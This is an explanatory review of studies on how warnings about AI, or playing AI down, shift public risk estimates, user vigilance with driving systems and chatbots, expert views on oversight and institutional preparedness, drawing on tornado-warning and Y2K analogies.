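Some researchers use no control group and instead survey the same people before and after a message. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a moderated conversation that included counterarguments, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the before-and-after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

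The median estimate of the chance that AI development, if largely unimpeded, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The jump looks large because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one. The average rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%.

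People who were new to the subject changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts found the case unconvincing. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

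This is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People may also have wanted to please the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. A control group could have shown how much estimates change when people answer the same question twice without hearing the talk.

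*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study by Existential Risk Observatory, has the same weakness but a less unusual audience. In it, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise. This is some evidence against the worry that warnings make the public want to win an arms race, though military and political leaders may react differently.

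### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why a warning failed to persuade some people. The research organisation had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers and categorised the reasons given by those who disagreed, allowing more than one reason per comment.

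| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people in the first row objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought climate change was more urgent. Some of these people might still support rules for AI, because they objected to how AI was ranked against other dangers rather than to the idea that it is dangerous. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, though the comparisons also make clear that the warning is about more than lost jobs. An experiment could test for a backlash by showing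 some people the statement without the comparison.

The people who said "not yet" or "not capable" rejected the warning because they thought AI was too weak. One pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. These comments date from 2023, and the Siri argument is much weaker now. But the comments suggest that a campaigner who removes every capability claim from a warning to avoid promoting AI may also remove what makes the danger believable.

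These percentages describe the reasons people gave, which may not be their actual reasons. Rethink Priorities didn't test whether answering an objection changes anyone's mind.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates a warning's claims about AI's capability from its claims about danger and then measures use and investment. There seems to be no published experiment on people's willingness to invest in AI after a danger claim, though one may exist. The natural design is a two-by-two experiment that randomly assigns each person to receive a capability claim, a danger claim, both or neither.

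Suppose everyone also gets $100 to divide between a fund of AI shares and a fund that tracks the whole market. The amounts in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Message | Example | Average amount in the AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A text of the same length about office furniture | $30 |
| Capability only | "AI can finish programming jobs that take an expert a whole day." | $40 |
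| Danger only | "AI companies can't reliably make their systems follow instructions." | $26 |
| Both | The two sentences together | $35 |

Both sides of the debate could cite these results. The full warning promotes AI compared with saying nothing, since it adds $5 to the AI fund, but it deters investors compared with the capability claim alone, since it removes $5. The right comparison depends on what the speaker would otherwise have said. A lab that was going to announce its model anyway should compare the last row with the second, while a campaigner who would otherwise have kept quiet should compare it with the first.

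The design also shows whether the two claims change each other's effect:

interaction = (both − capability only) − (danger only − neither)

In the table, the interaction is (35 − 40) − (26 − 30) = −1, so a danger claim puts investors off by about the same amount whether or not they have just heard that AI is powerful. A large positive interaction would support the idea that a danger claim makes a boast more convincing, while a large negative one would mean that a danger claim frightens people more when they believe AI is powerful.

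The danger-only message is the hardest part to write, because an AI that ignores instructions already sounds fairly capable. Researchers should therefore ask all participants afterwards how capable and how dangerous AI seems. If the danger-only message raises perceived capability, they will at least have measured the link between warnings of danger and perceived capability, which the promotion claim depends on.

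The experiments should measure choices that involve real money. Researchers could pay participants the value of their investments after a year. They could also offer a choice between cash and a chatbot subscription, then check a month later who was still using the chatbot. *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms* (Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, 2025) is a registered trial that varies the risk warnings on a real trading website. It isn't about AI, but it shows that such tests can use real money. Researchers could also vary whether the combined message comes from the head of an AI company, an academic or a government official.

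Such an experiment would need about 6,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of the four messages, and about 12,500 to detect an interaction of that size. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 across their three experiments, so this is expensive but possible.

Professional investors would need a separate experiment, because they control far more money than the public and may read a warning differently. They are also much harder to recruit. If researchers recruited 400 and showed each message to 100 of them, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most single messages produce.

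## Whether playing AI down makes people less careful

In several experiments, researchers gave people either a modest or a flattering description of a machine and then measured how closely they supervised it. The modest description usually led to more care or made no difference. Critics of playing AI down worry mainly that it makes governments and companies prepare less, but hardly anyone has tested this.

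### Drivers and the names of driving systems

The clearest evidence comes from cars. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) reports an experiment in which 90 people drove a Cadillac that could steer, accelerate and brake by itself on some motorways but needed constant supervision. Half had learned about the system from materials that called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed its abilities and convenience. The other half had learned about it from materials that called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions included all the important safety information and nothing false, but in the AutonoDrive video the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator rushed through the limitations in a flat voice.

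Afterwards almost everyone in both groups knew that they had to watch the road. But on a 31-mile drive, the AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to react when the system unexpectedly handed back control. The researchers had expected the two groups' beliefs to converge once people had driven the car, but many differences persisted and some grew.

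So people can know the rule about paying attention and still follow it less well after a flattering description than after a modest one. No group received a neutral description, so we can't tell whether the modest one made drivers more careful or the flattering one made them less careful. We also can't separate the effects of the name, pictures and tone, because they all changed together.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also describes a 2018 German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler. Some drivers read an introduction that raised their trust in an automated car, and others read one that lowered it. The more trusting drivers looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

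A system's name alone can change what people think is safe. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone about driving systems then on the market. Each driver heard two of five names, chosen at random, without the car's brand or any explanation. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others. Only Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers keep their hands off the wheel, so the names misled people about which system allowed it.

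Tesla, which makes Autopilot, told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used the system. The objection is fair because owners also get instructions and alerts from the car. In a later IIHS study of people who used these systems, Super Cruise users were the most likely to think it safe to watch videos, read or use a phone while driving, according to The Autopian's *New IIHS Study Confirms What We Suspected About Tesla's Autopilot*. This is probably because Super Cruise doesn't require a hand on the wheel. So a system's design can matter more than its name once people have used it for a while.

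In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The ruling was about Tesla's advertising claims, so it isn't evidence of how drivers behave.

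### General and specific warnings about chatbots

Unlike a driver, who can see the car drifting towards a barrier, a chatbot user usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one by looking at it, so even a suspicious user has to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates three things that researchers often confuse: doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

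The review covers 18 studies. Nearly all of them measured whether people acted on the AI's answers, and far fewer directly measured whether people doubted or checked those answers. General warnings that AI can be wrong had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them about as much as before.

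More specific information worked better. In three kinds of task, people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where a particular system tended to fail. Citing sources also helped, presumably because it made answers easier to check. But explaining an answer could make people rely on it more even when it was wrong.

"AI is overhyped" is a general warning, so on this evidence it should do little to make users careful. A lawyer would benefit more from hearing that a chatbot invents court cases. Giving that warning doesn't require playing AI down, because the same chatbot may be excellent at summarising real cases.

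Bluntly describing AI as a mere machine has a small effect under some conditions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 604 Americans to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time.

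People gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself, when its viewers agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. A modest description therefore seems to help people act on errors they can see. No video could do much about wrong answers that were consistent, because the researchers had chosen subjects that few people know about. Participants agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance.

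Stating a system's accuracy can backfire. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which telling people a system's accuracy made them rely on it more. Someone who expects a machine to be right half of the time, for instance, will trust it more after hearing that the figure is 80%.

Descriptions of an AI's motives also affect trust. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told each of 310 participants that a mental health chatbot was caring, had no motives or was manipulative. Those who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and effective. After talking to it, 88% of those told it was caring believed that description, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed theirs. People may therefore resist an unflattering description more than a flattering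 one. The experiment measured impressions, though, so it can't show whether anyone became better at spotting bad advice.

Some users may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports comments suggesting this from a study of 52 people, but its figures are hard to trust because participants who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one.

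### When checking is worth the effort

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but more accurate when it was right. A message that lowers everyone's trust should therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this choice by treating careful work as a cost. In a simple version, a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and checking costs C but guarantees the right decision. A person who thinks the AI is right with probability p expects to get p by following it and 1 − C by checking, so it pays to check when

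1 − p > C.

Suppose that C is 0.05. A user who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time checks everything and makes no mistakes. A user who thinks it is right 97% of the time stops checking. If that estimate is correct, 3% of the second user's decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to more mistakes. The second user is still better off, averaging 0.97, while the first averages 0.95 after subtracting C for each check.

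The value of playing AI down therefore depends on whether the user was overestimating it. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the user believes 97%, correcting the user raises their average from 0.90 to 0.95. If the AI is right 97% of the time, persuading the user that the figure is 90% lowers their average from 0.97 to 0.95. The calculation changes when someone else suffers from the mistakes. A doctor who skips a check saves a few minutes while the patient bears the risk, so a hospital may reasonably want more checking than its doctors would choose.

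Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and had to pick the candidates who were best at mathematics. An international survey had measured the applicants' mathematical ability, so there was a right answer. Recruiters received either no advice or advice from a perfect AI, a good one or a worse one, and they knew which. Those with lower-quality AI spent longer on each application, followed the advice less automatically and made more accurate choices than those with higher-quality AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

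This is good evidence that confidence in a machine can make skilled people lazy. It is weaker evidence that descriptions of AI have this effect, because the AI labelled as worse was in fact worse, and the recruiters could learn that from its advice as well as its label. A better test would give everyone the same AI and change only what they were told about it.

All of this assumes that people decide whether to check AI's answers based on how much they trust it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking a chatbot may instead be a routine, like looking in the mirror before changing lanes. If so, a company that wants its staff to check sources would do better to make checking a normal step in the work than to lower their opinion of AI.

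### Knowledge and the sense of magic

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are generally more eager to use it. Most people expected the opposite, including all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked.

In one of the seven studies, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower on average, so ten more correct answers would correspond to a rating about half a point lower. The same pattern appeared in a comparison of 27 countries and in people's reports of how often they had used AI in the previous six months.

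Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. A love poem seems to require feelings, so someone who doesn't know how a language model works may be awed when it writes one, while someone who knows about training data is less amazed. When the researchers asked instead about tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to let it do them.

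Tully and colleagues suggest that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal. But explaining how a chatbot works is different from calling it feeble, and these studies give no reason to think that calling it feeble would have the same effect. The people who knew more about AI thought it was more capable than the others did, and they feared it less, so their lower enthusiasm did not come from a low opinion of what AI can do.

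The researchers also measured people's knowledge without trying to change it, so something else about well-informed people could explain the difference. And people can be keen to use AI and still be careful with it. A keen user who checks everything may be safer than a reluctant one who doesn't know what to check. The students' scale partly mixes keenness with carelessness, since its fourth point was letting the AI do the assignment but checking the facts, and its fifth was handing in the AI's work unchecked.

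### Experts and the off switch

There is much less evidence on institutional preparedness, and the most relevant survey measured beliefs rather than preparedness. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

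The survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people less complacent. People who already worry about losing control of AI have a reason to read about oversight, so the worry may have come first. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship, and almost all of them firmly rejected the statement about turning AI off.

The numbers are also small. About 23% of the sample, or roughly 26 people, knew the term well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who agreed were about four people. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap between the groups from 26 percentage points to 19. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views.

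Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages. Three were warnings, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages played AI down. No passage clearly changed people's views, but only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, so it would have detected only a large effect.

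Two other answers are more informative about deflationary beliefs. Although 42% of the experts agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the experts agreed with both. They consider human-level AI remote but still think researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, which is close to the position of "AI as Normal Technology".

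### Officials and companies

A more direct test would look for safeguards that somebody delayed because they thought AI was overhyped. Such cases are hard to identify because people who oppose a safeguard usually have several reasons, and those they give in public are often about something else. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. When President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025, the stated aim was to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Both men treated AI as important. Trump's reason is closer to hype than to playing AI down, since a government has more reason not to slow down a technology that seems valuable.

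The Trump administration's later record is the best candidate for a case in which playing AI down made people less careful. Its advisers dismissed predictions of imminent human-level AI, and it showed little patience for warnings until Mythos appeared. But those advisers already disliked regulation, so their low expectations of AI may have made no difference. Evidence from inside the administration, such as a memo cancelling a safeguard because progress had stalled, would help to settle this.

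Professional audiences do respond in other ways to messages that play AI down. AI shares fell in August 2025 after a report that most companies were getting nothing from AI. But selling a share takes seconds, and an investor can expect lower profits without deciding anything about security.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, raises the possibility that doubts about transformative AI could lead to too little investment in long-term safety. The worry is sensible, but the survey measured people's expectations of AI, not spending on safety. No published study seems to have given officials or managers a message playing down AI and then measured what they prepared for.

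In the meantime, some arithmetic suggests which safeguards are most at risk. An organisation should pay for a safeguard if

probability of harm × loss prevented > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on backups and better network security, which would save it $200 million if hackers using AI attacked. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 0.5%, so an administrator who hears that AI is overhyped and lowers the estimate from 10% to 1% should still spend the money. Suppose the hospital is also considering a $10 million system that would prevent a $200 million loss, but only in an attack by highly autonomous AI. That system is worthwhile only if the probability of such an attack is above 5%, so the same drop in the estimate would lead the administrator to reject it.

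*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for governments. It recommends some preparations whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their capabilities and setting up forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only if it arrives soon. Someone who wants to play AI down without encouraging complacency could therefore name the preparations that are worth making anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. But this reasoning assumes that officials weigh the options rationally, and some may stop reading once they are told AI is overhyped.

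### The cost of false alarms

People who defend playing AI down can reply that exaggerated warnings also make people less careful. The best evidence for this theory, called warning fatigue, comes from weather warnings.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published a study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. For each area, they calculated the share of recent tornado warnings that were false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed. Where this share was higher, tornadoes killed and injured more people, after allowing for differences such as storm strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. The natural explanation is that people who had sheltered for nothing several times stopped sheltering.

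But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and a later study casts doubt on the explanation. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no relationship between residents' estimates of the false-alarm rate and the real rate in their county. The real rate also did not predict whether people said they took shelter. The survey makes the figures on deaths harder to explain, but it doesn't refute them, because people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

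In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided over a series of simulated nights whether to pay for salting a town's roads. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms, recommending salt when the roads did not freeze. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and a slight reduction in the rate made no clear difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, and people then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

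That last result is the most likely to carry over to AI. "There is a 5% chance of catastrophe this decade" is harder to discredit than "catastrophe is coming". Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a scientist's forecast is right and that there is no risk at all. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, their confidence in the forecast should fall from 50% to about 49% if the scientist said 5%, and to about 9% if the scientist said 90%. Real audiences are less forgiving, and may remember only that a scientist predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen.

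In other respects, tornadoes are a poor analogy for AI. People in Oklahoma hear many tornado warnings and sometimes see a tornado, so they can learn how often to trust the warnings. Nobody can learn this about warnings of extinction, because no one would be left to learn from a correct one. Until then, even a reasonable warning of extinction looks like a false alarm. The analogy works better for warnings about particular models and dates. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 came to look like a false alarm, but governments still took the warning about Mythos seriously, perhaps because other people could check the flaws that Mythos had found.

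The year 2000 computer problem resembles the argument over AI more closely, because people still disagree about whether it was a false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States and had few serious failures, and many American schools had also done little and come to no harm. People who worked on the repairs reply that their work prevented failures. They can add that countries which started late depended less on old computers and got some of their software from companies that had already fixed it.

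Some of the failures show that the danger was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The most reasonable conclusion is that many of the repairs to important systems were necessary and that many others could have waited until something broke. The comparison with Italy suggests that too much was spent overall, but it can't show which repairs mattered.

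Consultants also earned a lot of money from the year 2000 warnings, but they were selling repairs. A lab that warns about AI and sells AI is in a more awkward position, because it sells the thing it warns about. The exception is when the product is itself the repair, as when Mythos finds flaws so that companies can fix them.

If those companies fix enough of the flaws and no great wave of attacks follows, people will probably accuse Anthropic of raising a false alarm. The year 2000 dispute lasted partly because few people had recorded which systems would have failed without repairs. For Mythos, software companies could keep such a record by testing each flaw before repairing it to see whether an attacker could have used it. Nobody can keep an equivalent record for loss of control over AI, because there is no list of faults to fix or date by which to fix them.
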